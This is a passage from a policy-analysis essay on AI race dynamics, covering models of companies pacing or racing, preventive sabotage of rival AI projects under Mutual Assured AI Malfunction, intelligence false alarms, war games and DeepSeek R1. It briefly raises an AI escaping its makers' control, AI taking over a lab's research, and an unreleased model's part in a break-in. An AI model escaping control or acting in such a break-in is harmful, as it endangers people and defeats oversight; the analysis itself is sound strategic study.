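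Two quantities determine whether pacing can last. The first is the extra growth in profit when both companies race instead of pacing, (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example. The second is the extra growth for a company that races while its rival keeps pacing, (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. The second is larger because, when both companies race, the rival's progress cancels half the gain.

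When the hazard is below 0.5, a company would rather have a race than a slowdown, even if its rival reacts at once, so pacing fails however transparent the companies are. When the hazard is at least 1, a company doesn't benefit from cheating even if its rival never reacts, so pacing can last without any monitoring. Between 0.5 and 1, both companies prefer pacing to a race, but each would like to race while the other paces, so pacing can last only if the rival responds to cheating soon enough.

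### The longest lag that pacing can survive

Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, L, which is how long a new model stays internal before it earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival. Each company develops slowly until it sees that the other has sped up, and then races forever. A company that cheats therefore gets a head start of L before its rival responds.

If both companies pace, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 and lose value at a rate of 3. Measured in units of current profit, pacing is worth

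1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.4.

Now suppose the hazard is 0.8 and one company cheats. Until its rival responds, its profit grows at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. After subtracting the discount rate of 3 and the hazard of 0.8, the expected value of that profit shrinks at a rate of 2.3. Once the rival races too, profit grows at only 1 and its expected value shrinks at 2.8. Cheating is therefore worth

(1 − e^(−2.3L)) / 2.3 + e^(−2.3L) / 2.8.

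The first term covers the head start and the second covers the race that follows. With a lag of 0.2, cheating is worth 0.386, so the company does better to keep pacing. With a lag of 0.6, cheating is worth 0.415, so the company cheats. Cheating and pacing are equally good when e^(−2.3L) is 0.448, so the maximum lag at which pacing holds is about 0.35.

With a hazard of 0.6, the same calculation uses 2.1 and 2.6 in place of 2.3 and 2.8. The break-even point is then at e^(−2.1L) = 0.832, and the maximum lag is only about 0.09. Other hazards give the following limits:

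| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

A longer lag helps a cheater because the rival's response can't undo the lead. During a lag of 0.35, the cheater develops at speed 1 and its rival at 0.5, so the cheater ends up 0.175 ahead. It keeps that lead when the rival starts to race, and its profit stays about 19% higher than if the two had started the race even.

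Rivals need to see each other's models sooner when the danger is milder, because the danger itself then does less to deter cheating. A company already loses a lot by going above the safety threshold when the danger is severe, so it needs only a small extra reason not to. When the danger is mild, the company is deterred mainly by the race that would follow, and if rivals respond late, they take away little of what it has gained.

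Visibility makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Racing is also an equilibrium at every lag and every level of danger. If a company expects its rival to race regardless, slowing down costs it profit without reducing the risk, because the rival's model will still be above the threshold. Even with full transparency, companies that expect each other to race would need some way to switch to pacing together.

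The model's time unit has no fixed length. If it is a year, pacing can continue with a lag of up to about 18 weeks at a hazard of 0.8, but less than five weeks at 0.6. The six weeks Mythos Preview spent in-house would be within the first limit but over the second. However, a hazard of 0.6 a year means a 45% chance of disaster within a year, and few companies discount the future as steeply as the example requires. If the unit is ten years, the discount rate is a more ordinary 30% a year, and the limits on the lag become three and a half years and about ten months. But full-speed progress then raises a company's profit by only 20% a year, which seems slow for a frontier developer. The example is therefore more useful for comparing situations than for setting a deadline.

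### More companies, disputed danger and a lag that companies choose

Pacing is probably harder with more than two companies. Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* holds for any number of companies if each sees every stop immediately, since each stop leads to the next. But trust is more fragile with more rivals. A company that is 90% sure of each of four rivals, judged independently, is only 66% sure of all four. Fudenberg and Koh also suspect that if the hazard depends on how many companies are near the frontier, the first to stop might encourage the others to continue by making it less dangerous to do so. However, more companies also means more people watching for cheats.

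The models also assume that everyone knows the hazard. If one company in the example thinks the hazard is 0.8 and the other thinks it is 0.45, the second will race even if it can see everything its rival does. Disclosing capabilities would not settle that disagreement, because the companies could agree on what an AI system can do and still disagree about how dangerous it is.

Some of the people most worried about AI give risk estimates that would be too low to support pacing in this model. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, Axios reported. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. At that risk, companies that cared only about profit would race if racing made both companies' profits grow even five percentage points a year faster than pacing. This comparison is rough, because Hubinger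 gave a minimum for extinction alone and the risk may be concentrated in later years. Executives also have reasons besides profit to avoid human extinction, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies that take wider losses into account would find pacing easier.

In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each advance permanently raises a background risk of disaster that remains even after development stops. Companies in this model stop only if further progress would raise that risk fast enough. A higher but steady risk makes them race for longer, because a company that already expects disaster has little future profit to protect.

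In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, internal models neither earn money nor cause harm before deployment. Both assumptions are doubtful. Developers use internal models in their own research, and an unreleased one played a key part in the Hugging Face break-in. If profit and danger both started as soon as a model existed, the limits in the example wouldn't change, because the two effects cancel out. It matters more if one comes before the other:

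| What happens before the rival can see the model | Longest lag at hazard 0.8 | Longest lag at hazard 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither profit nor danger | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Both profit and danger | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Profit only | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Danger only | No limit | No limit |

The last row applies to a company that starts racing at once and never slows down. It would risk its existing business before earning anything from the new model, so cheating would not be worthwhile. The theoretical model caps every company at the same top speed. But a company whose internal AI model accelerated its research could build a larger lead during the lag and keep extending it after its rival reacted. Pacing would then hold only if the lag were shorter.

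Faster safety work makes secrecy easier to tolerate. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the hazard stays at 0.6, the maximum lag triples from about 0.09 to 0.28. A higher safety speed lets both companies develop faster without danger, so they give up less by pacing. Governments that can't get companies to disclose sooner might make a slowdown easier to sustain by paying for safety research, if that research raises the threshold.

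The threat to race forever after one violation may be less credible than it is in the model, because both companies may still prefer to talk and return to pacing after one catches the other cheating. A company that expects forgiveness has more reason to cheat, so pacing would again require a shorter lag. Milder penalties could also encourage cheating if they let the cheater keep its lead.

The lag is fixed in the model, and neither company chooses it. A real rival might discover cheating earlier through a leak, or later if the cheater hides it well. If the time of discovery is random, as *Racing to Ruin* assumes, pacing at a hazard of 0.8 can be sustained up to an average delay of about 0.54, compared with 0.35 for a fixed lag. Random timing helps because early discovery hurts the cheater more than discovery that is late by the same amount benefits it.

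A company that controls its own release dates can also lengthen the lag between building a model and releasing it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who had endorsed Amodei's call, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment. Withholding them would help if only deployed models were dangerous, but rivals would know less about how far each company had got, and each could build a large hidden lead to release later. A company that cheated on a slowdown by hiding a model would also delay its own income, which limits how long it would want to hide it.

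Companies can also shorten the lag by revealing internal progress before deployment, for instance through evaluators who work inside each company. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to do this. If the hazard is 0.6, cutting the lag from 0.2 to 0.05 is enough to make pacing sustainable. Rivals would need to see only the capability level, so a company could in principle keep its methods secret. A company that keeps its internal models' capabilities ambiguous makes an agreement harder to sustain even when it has slowed down as promised, because its rivals can't tell that it isn't cheating.

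## Could uncertainty about an AI project lead a rival state to attack it?

A state that fears a foreign AI project can attack it instead of racing against it. Such an attack would usually be preventive, based on a forecast of what the project might become. Deliberate ambiguity makes that forecast less reliable. This can protect the project from a rival that isn't very worried, but it can also provoke one that already suspects a serious threat.

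### Why states fight over expected shifts in power

War takes lives and money from both sides, so two states that agree on how a war would probably end should be able to settle on similar terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments may still go to war. Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to mislead. The two sides may also be unable to commit to a deal that both would prefer to war.

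The commitment problem can cause a war even if neither state has secrets. Suppose that two states dispute something worth 100, and that each has an even chance of winning a war over it but would lose 10 by fighting. War is worth 40 to each, so both would rather split the prize evenly. Now suppose that one state will soon finish an AI system that raises its chance of winning to 90%. War will then be worth 80 to that state, which leaves at most 20 for the other in any settlement. The other state does better by fighting now, while war is still worth 40 to it. To prevent this, the state building the AI would gladly promise a permanent even split, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once the system was ready.

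Powell (2006) shows that the same mechanism can cause pre-emptive attacks and wars over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia during the Munich Crisis. Advanced AI chips may be a modern example, since a state that gave them up in one negotiation would be weaker in the next. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state builds superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. It treats the commitment problem as a bigger danger than private information.

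In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) examine what happens when a state might be arming in secret. If its rival could see every military investment, the threat of preventive war would deter the state from arming, and there would be peace. If the rival can't see them, the state may be tempted to arm secretly and reveal the weapon once it is finished. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. They also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to target states that aren't arming.

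Bas and Coe (2016) model a state that follows a rival's nuclear programme through imperfect intelligence. The state has little reason to attack a programme that seems years from success, so an attack is most likely when the state believes, rightly or wrongly, that the weapon is close.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the leading AI powers can already stop each other's most dangerous projects, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In their view, a state's rivals have reason to fear its superintelligence whether or not the state can control it. An AI that escaped control could endanger everyone, while one that obeyed its makers might let them dominate every other country. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to disable a threatening project before it is finished.

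Hendrycks and colleagues also think that states can attack a rival's AI project fairly easily. Frontier AI needs huge data centres, which are hard to hide or defend. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and insiders and hackers could still compromise it. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that if leaders understand this, they won't bid for dominance.

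MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. But nuclear deterrence relies on punishment, whereas MAIM works mainly by denial, deterring a state because it expects its project to fail. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a closer precedent from the early 1960s, when the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

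Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on an escalation ladder, a ranking of responses from mild to severe. It would start with spying and rise through covert and open sabotage to physical attacks on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities. The ladder is meant to stop a government from mistaking a limited attack for the start of a general war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them, much as a 1972 treaty limited missile defences. They warn that even rumours of a rival fortifying its data centres could cause alarm.

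"Superintelligence Strategy" treats an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to build its successors, as the most important activity to deter. If this made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take one year, and the first state to manage it might gain a lasting lead. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence regime the paper describes, a project could be attacked before it reaches that stage if even one rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk.

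### What rivals can observe

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states can't see each other's progress well enough for MAIM to be stable. They can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms or more efficient use of data can matter just as much, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed when it surprised American officials in January 2025. Chip purchases can also mislead. Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and the United States concluding that China is about to pull ahead.

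Rapid AI progress makes an attack more likely, because a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before foreign spies understand what has happened. A government that knows this may attack without waiting for better evidence. A rival that expects such an attack then has a reason to attack first.

Spies would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some spread over several sites. He thinks Chinese spies currently have the easier task, because American companies protect their secrets poorly and Chinese companies have close ties to a government with few limits on surveillance at home. American analysts can at least study the models that Chinese companies release openly.

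Spying on a rival's AI project can itself raise tensions. A spy who learns how close the rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the rival can't easily tell whether the spy is monitoring its progress or stealing its technology. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false information that makes its AI look weaker than it is. If a rival discovers the deception, it will trust that state's reassurances less, even when they are true.

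Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but see this as a reason to build the communication and inspection arrangements that MAIM recommends. They also say that in most forecasts, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond.

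The reply is right that a worried government might attack even if no one had written about MAIM, but it doesn't show that foreign governments would recognise a recursion when it began. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could only roughly estimate the company's pace, and a foreign intelligence service would normally have much less access. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the start of a recursion is itself blurry, and that a state could approach it in small steps without giving its rival an obvious moment to act.

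Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat doesn't need a precise red line, meaning a stated limit that would trigger a response. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but haven't said how destructive it would have to be. No rival has taken down the American power grid. This is a good argument for ambiguity about how a state will respond, but a weaker one for tolerating ambiguity about what a rival is doing. Everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a foreign government might not notice that AI had taken over a laboratory's research.

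In the same essay, Hendrycks and Khoja answer an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who point out that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up voluntarily or rivals sabotage it, so it may as well try, and secrecy improves its chances of succeeding. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat of sabotage can still push a determined state towards less dangerous methods and force it to divert money from research to protection. That would slow a bid for superintelligence, which is a more modest achievement than deterring one.

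### How a false alarm could lead to an attack

The quality of a rival state's intelligence affects whether it decides to attack. For example, suppose that a dangerous foreign AI project would do the rival 100 units of harm if it succeeded, and that attacking the project would do the rival 20 units of harm, including the risk of retaliation. If an attack is sure to work, it is worthwhile whenever the rival thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the project is dangerous.

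The state initially puts the probability that the project is dangerous at 10%, so it does not attack. Its intelligence service, which flags 80% of dangerous projects and 20% of harmless ones, issues a warning. Out of 1,000 projects, 100 would be dangerous, and the service would flag 80 of them along with 180 of the 900 harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the warning raises the state's estimate from 10% to 80 in 260, or 31%. The state now attacks, and 69% of such attacks hit harmless projects.

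If the service cuts its false alarm rate to 2%, it flags only 18 harmless projects, and after a warning the state believes there is an 82% chance that the project is dangerous. If the state has no warning system, it never attacks, but every dangerous project goes ahead. A more suspicious state, which puts the chance of danger at 30% from the start, would attack without a warning. The table compares the two states.

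| Initial belief that a project is dangerous | Intelligence available | Harmless projects attacked (per 1,000 projects) | Dangerous projects left alone (per 1,000 projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 20% false alarms | 180 | 20 |
| 10% | 2% false alarms | 18 | 20 |
| 30% | None | 700 | 0 |
| 30% | 20% false alarms | 140 | 60 |
| 30% | 2% false alarms | 14 | 60 |

The same unreliable service makes one state more dangerous and the other less so. A warning gives the state that starts at 10% a reason to attack. If no warning comes, the state that starts at 30% lowers its belief to about 10% and has a reason to hold back. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, warnings cause attacks by states whose initial belief is between about 6% and 20%, while the lack of a warning prevents attacks by states that start between 20% and 50%.

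If a developer hides its capabilities so well that the service can't tell dangerous projects from harmless ones, each state is back to having no intelligence. This protects the developer from a state that starts at 10% but guarantees an attack by one that starts at 30%. Whether deliberate ambiguity protects a developer therefore depends on how suspicious its rivals already are, which the developer may not know.

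A state might still act on its intelligence service's warnings even if most of them were wrong. Without intelligence reports, a state that sees a 10% chance that a project is dangerous expects to lose 10 per project. Acting on the unreliable warnings lowers that to 7.2, because the state stops most of the dangerous projects. Much of the harm from its mistakes falls on the owners of the harmless projects.

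States would make those mistakes more often if they had less to lose by attacking. If the state lost 5 by attacking instead of 20, it would attack at any belief above 5%, so even the less suspicious state would act without a warning. This is a problem for a recommendation in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states improve their ability to disable AI projects without physical force. Each attack would do less damage, but governments would also be tempted to act on weaker evidence. Debs and Monteiro's result about effective preventive wars suggests the same.

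The threat of attack deters a developer only if restraint also makes the developer safer. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, notes that a deterrent threat must include some reassurance that a state won't suffer anyway if it complies. In the example, suppose the watching state initially sees a 10% chance that the project is dangerous, and its intelligence has a 20% false-alarm rate. A developer that keeps its project harmless then lowers its chance of being attacked from 80% to 20%. With a 2% false-alarm rate, the chance falls from 80% to 2%. But if the watching state starts at 30% and has no intelligence on the project, it attacks whatever the developer does, so restraint doesn't make the developer any safer.

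Having several rivals adds to the danger, because an attack by the most suspicious government with the least reliable spies may be enough to end a project. If three states that start at 10% watch a harmless project independently, each with a 20% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one of them attacks is 49%. Real intelligence services share sources and make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower.

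### Would a faster race be safer?

RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned the papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), which focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or surpasses people across most kinds of intellectual work. The contributors disagree about whether the speed of AI development or the uncertainty around it is the greater threat to peace.

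Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives. States that can't tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive tend to assume the worst and arm in response, which alarms the rival. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Moving quickly and openly through the period before AGI would leave less time for such mistakes. Once AGI arrives, it might help governments predict how others would react to their decisions.

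Miles Brundage considers the speed of AI development dangerous. Competition encourages companies to shorten their safety tests, and he notes that outside testing of new models often lasts days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He also fears that a state convinced that a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons could feel compelled to strike first. The Cold War rivals had years to develop shared ideas, diplomatic contacts and ways of building trust, but AI could change the strategic situation in weeks.

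The false-alarm example supports both Kreps and Brundage. If an intelligence service assesses a harmless project once a year, with a 20% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 67% over five years but only 36% over two, which supports Kreps. But a slower race gives governments more time to check a warning, which supports Brundage. Suppose a state initially sees a 10% chance that any given project is dangerous. If it attacks only after two independent assessments have both flagged a project, it attacks 36 harmless projects out of every 1,000 projects assessed, compared with 180 if it acts on one assessment. It also misses 36 dangerous projects instead of 20, so a state that feels short of time may not wait for the second assessment.

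Kreps's argument seems to depend more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, and she acknowledges that a state may lose out by being open if its rival isn't. Without that openness, a fast race would leave governments just as uncertain and give them less time to think. Even published scores would help less than she hopes, because developers struggle to measure their own best models.

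Their forecasts also affect how much they disagree. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, which would leave a long period of uncertainty to shorten. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, little of that period is left, so rushing through it would gain very little.

### Hiding a project or reassuring its rivals

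In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for peace than what it can really do. A state may launch a preventive attack because it expects a rival's AI to make it powerless, even if the AI would never have worked. He sorts the ways of preventing such an attack into three strategies, which a government can combine:

| Strategy | How it discourages an attack | Main weakness |
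|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Defences, concealment and backup facilities make success unlikely | Expensive, and the attacker can look for whatever remains exposed |
| Threaten and respond | The attacker expects retaliation | Hard to make credible against small attacks that nobody can trace |
| Reassure and reward | Leaving the project alone looks better than attacking | Rivals may distrust promises, and governments can break them |

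Mueller lists concealment as a form of protection, because an attacker that can't find its target is less likely to destroy it. But a government that hides its AI facilities may convince its rival that it has something alarming to hide, as Saddam Hussein's evasions did with Washington. Transparency can reassure a rival, but it can also show the rival where to strike.

A government could reduce this conflict by revealing what its AI can do but not where every critical component is. Hiding the location of its most important facilities makes an attack harder, while hiding their purpose mostly makes rivals more suspicious. Large data centres would be difficult to hide because satellites can find them, and rivals would still need a reason to believe what the state told them.

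The threat of retaliation deters large attacks better than small ones. Mueller thinks that American and Chinese military power, including nuclear weapons, would discourage either country from openly bombing the other's AI facilities. An attacker that expects to remain anonymous has much less to fear. The victim may not even know that it was attacked, because training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues observe. This creates a second kind of false alarm, in which a state mistakes an ordinary failure for sabotage and retaliates against a rival that did nothing.

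Supporters of MAIM want states to deliberately remain partly exposed. Delaney notes that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence might advise American developers to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see more of what the developers were doing and stop a project without using physical force. This would have a considerable drawback, since weak security also helps thieves.

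Mueller advises a country ahead in the race not to publicly oversell AGI's military potential when its rival is worried about falling behind. He adds that the American government has little influence over how AGI is portrayed, because AI companies attract investment by overselling it. A company's boast could therefore raise a foreign government's initial suspicion and make an attack more likely, even if that government's spies learned nothing new.

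### How much would the loser of the race have to fear?

A preventive attack makes sense only if letting the rival's project continue would be very dangerous for the attacker. Fearon, whose 1995 article explained how expected shifts in power cause war, doubts that AGI would be that dangerous to a nuclear-armed state. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to enable either a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence against nuclear weapons. Thousands of steps in a disarming strike would have to go right the first time, and the attacker would have no realistic way to test the whole plan. The defender could also respond to new dangers by adding decoys or moving its weapons unpredictably.

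He uses North Korea to show how much protection even a small arsenal gives. The country has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. If China or the United States lost the race to AGI, it would still have many more nuclear weapons than North Korea. AGI might make the winner much richer and help it in smaller conflicts, but it wouldn't let the winner conquer the loser.

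In the false-alarm example, a smaller potential loss makes the state less willing to attack. If its nuclear weapons reduce the loss it would suffer from a dangerous foreign project from 100 to 40, an attack that brings a loss of 20 is worthwhile only if the state believes the project is more than 50% likely to be dangerous. The unreliable warning raises that belief to only 31%, so it no longer triggers an attack. If the project's owner has nuclear weapons, attacking is riskier, which raises the threshold further.

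Lonergan reports Edward Geist's related argument that AI may be more useful for deception than for finding hidden targets. If so, a state could remain unsure where its rival's missiles were, and both sides would keep their ability to retaliate. This uncertainty makes an attack less tempting, unlike uncertainty about whether a rival's AI project is about to succeed.

Her own doubts are about deterring states from developing superintelligence. A government can't make a clear threat if it can't describe the system it wants to prevent or identify reliable signs that a rival is close to building it. She thinks it may be easier to deter particular military uses of AI, because the threat can refer to a specific act. This alternative would make sense if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will last. But if superintelligence could destroy a rival's ability to retaliate, a threat to punish its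 use would come too late.

The leaders who could order an attack would also have to accept Fearon's argument. Mueller's point about belief applies here too, since a leader who wrongly thinks that AGI will make nuclear weapons useless has the same motive to attack as one who is right. Fearon considers a deliberate first strike unlikely but acknowledges that fear of one could make a crisis more dangerous, and that states may build more weapons to protect their arsenals.

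Delaney turns these disagreements into a rough estimate, with the United States in the lead and China as the possible attacker. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China expects that, he gives a 60% chance that it would act strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If both hold, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that MAIM accurately describes what will happen.

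The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, which could lead to a major war. These are one analyst's judgements, and Delaney notes that the last two probabilities affect each other because China may hold back if it expects the United States to escalate. They still suggest that someone can find MAIM plausible yet consider it a very dangerous way to slow AI development.

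### When nobody knows who will win

A state has less reason to attack a rival's AI project if it thinks it can still win the race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to superintelligence carries a significant risk of great-power war unless rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project or think they can win. They think a project of the necessary size would be almost impossible to keep secret. If a state leaves its rivals unsure who is ahead, they might find it easier to believe they can win, but they would then probably keep racing.

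Delaney and Mueller both suggest that China could also let American companies take the lead and then copy their advances, in which case sabotage would destroy the research it hoped to use. That strategy depends on the gap staying small. If Chinese leaders came to believe that they could never catch up, they would lose one of their main reasons for restraint.

K. Eric Drexler expects uncertainty about AI to last and thinks it can give states a reason to cooperate. In AI Prospects, he points out that even a government that leads today can't be sure which methods will matter next, what its rival has stolen or how its systems would perform in a war. In 2023, American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. A government that can't be confident of winning has reason to seek arrangements that would protect it if it lost.

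Drexler also warns that removing this uncertainty could be dangerous, because if one side were clearly going to win, the other might take extreme measures, possibly including the use of nuclear weapons. Kreps wants states to know what their rivals have now, while Drexler wants them to remain unsure who will eventually win. Accurate information could satisfy both if the two projects were roughly equal. If one were far ahead, that information could provoke the extreme measures Drexler fears.

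A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that fear of losing AGI's first-mover advantage would instead push each side to release an unfinished and unsafe system before the other could. The threat of sabotage could add to this pressure, because a state that expects an attack has a reason to finish quickly. The argument depends on the winner taking everything, which Fearon disputes, but the pressure would exist as long as leaders believed it.

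Ambiguity about who is ahead probably protects a leading project best while the race is close. As the lead grows, hiding it becomes harder and more important, since a rival that discovers the lead late may conclude that it has only weeks to act. Revealing the lead earlier would give the rival more time to negotiate, but also to plan an attack.

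## How do rivals react to hidden or surprising AI capabilities?

Theory alone can't settle whether a hidden lead delays an attack or provokes one. War games give some evidence, because players act as rival governments and companies and have to deal with projects they can't see. Several real surprises in 2025 and 2026 give more, but nearly all involved models that a company had announced or released.

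### Secret projects in 43 war games

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw lessons from 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

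The players form four teams, two governments and two technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as signing a treaty or hacking a rival, and decides which AI research to pursue. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose. A team can also keep an action or research project secret, and the facilitator then works out the result with that team alone. Players therefore know that rivals may have secret projects but not whether they do, which is close to capability ambiguity.

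Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of model weights or research secrets by rival teams among the most common events in all the games. Late in a game, one alliance often led in research while the other led in hacking, so a single theft could wipe out the research lead. Players who hadn't protected their work sometimes discovered this only near the end.

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In one example, China and Tencent learn from published research or spying that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is working on the most advanced kind of AI, and they hack Alphabet to halt the work. Alphabet could have avoided this attack while the project stayed secret, but with so much spying in the game, such projects rarely stayed secret for long.

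The companies in the game also "almost always" raced to advance when all research was public. A published breakthrough could let several teams finish on the same turn.

Secret research also undermined the few treaties to slow down or to build the final system jointly. The facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. In almost every game, the facilitator gave the team about to launch the final system a chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team took it.

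Growing hacking power seemed to destabilise the games more than military build-ups did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest this may be because teams can build up hacking power in secret, while armies grow in public. They add that players also thought hacking broke fewer norms than military force, so secrecy may not be the reason.

The games are weak evidence about secrecy because the facilitators never ran matched games with and without it. They had written up only 17 of the 43 games on their standard form, and they were judging a game they had designed. Most players came from Europe and North America and had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave. Players also know when a game is about to end, so they can start a war on the last turn without facing the consequences.

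### Reacting to a rival in plain view

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond to a rival when they can see its last move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. They analysed the choices of 338 people, who played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won a prize, but each Unsafe choice raised the risk that a winner would lose everything.

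People tended to copy their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%.

The effect of being ahead is less certain than the paper's title suggests. It was only just statistically significant, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival. Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns by exploring the data after their preregistered predictions failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no clear difference, and a player's general appetite for risk didn't predict Unsafe choices.

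*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with human players in the same game. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in the first five rounds, while the models' rates ranged from 17% to 83%. In a statistical model that predicted people's choices, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the weight. The figure was 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, so the outcome of a simulated race can depend heavily on which model plays the rival.

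Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves out uncertainty about real capabilities. A player who couldn't see the rival's moves would not be provoked by an Unsafe choice or reassured by a Safe one. If people mostly copy what they see, a developer that hides a reckless project might keep a rival careful, while one that hides a careful project could miss a chance to encourage caution.

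### DeepSeek R1 and the news that something is possible

A rival can learn a great deal from a model without knowing how its developer built it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and said little about its methods. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the release still settled competitors' main question, whether this approach would work at scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after o1.

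News of a rival's success makes similar research less risky. Suppose a project costs $10 million and a company thinks it has a 20% chance of working. The project is worth trying only if success would bring in more than $50 million. If a competitor's success raises the company's estimate to 80%, that threshold falls to $12.5 million.

DeepSeek might have built R1 at about the same time without o1. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek published the training method it later used for R1. News that something is possible also helps rivals less when the remaining work needs rare factories and skills. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades.

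DeepSeek surprised the Americans when it released R1 on 20 January 2025 for anyone to download. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recounts that most people had never heard of the company, yet its model rivalled the best American ones at a much lower claimed cost. The investor Marc Andreessen described R1 as AI's Sputnik moment. On 27 January, the American chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in American stock market history.

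American companies said they would move faster. Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released a small reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but it had announced the model in December and already planned to release it around the end of January. Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out DeepSeek's techniques, according to Arbel and Tokson. If so, Meta tried to copy DeepSeek even though it had one of the largest AI budgets in the world.

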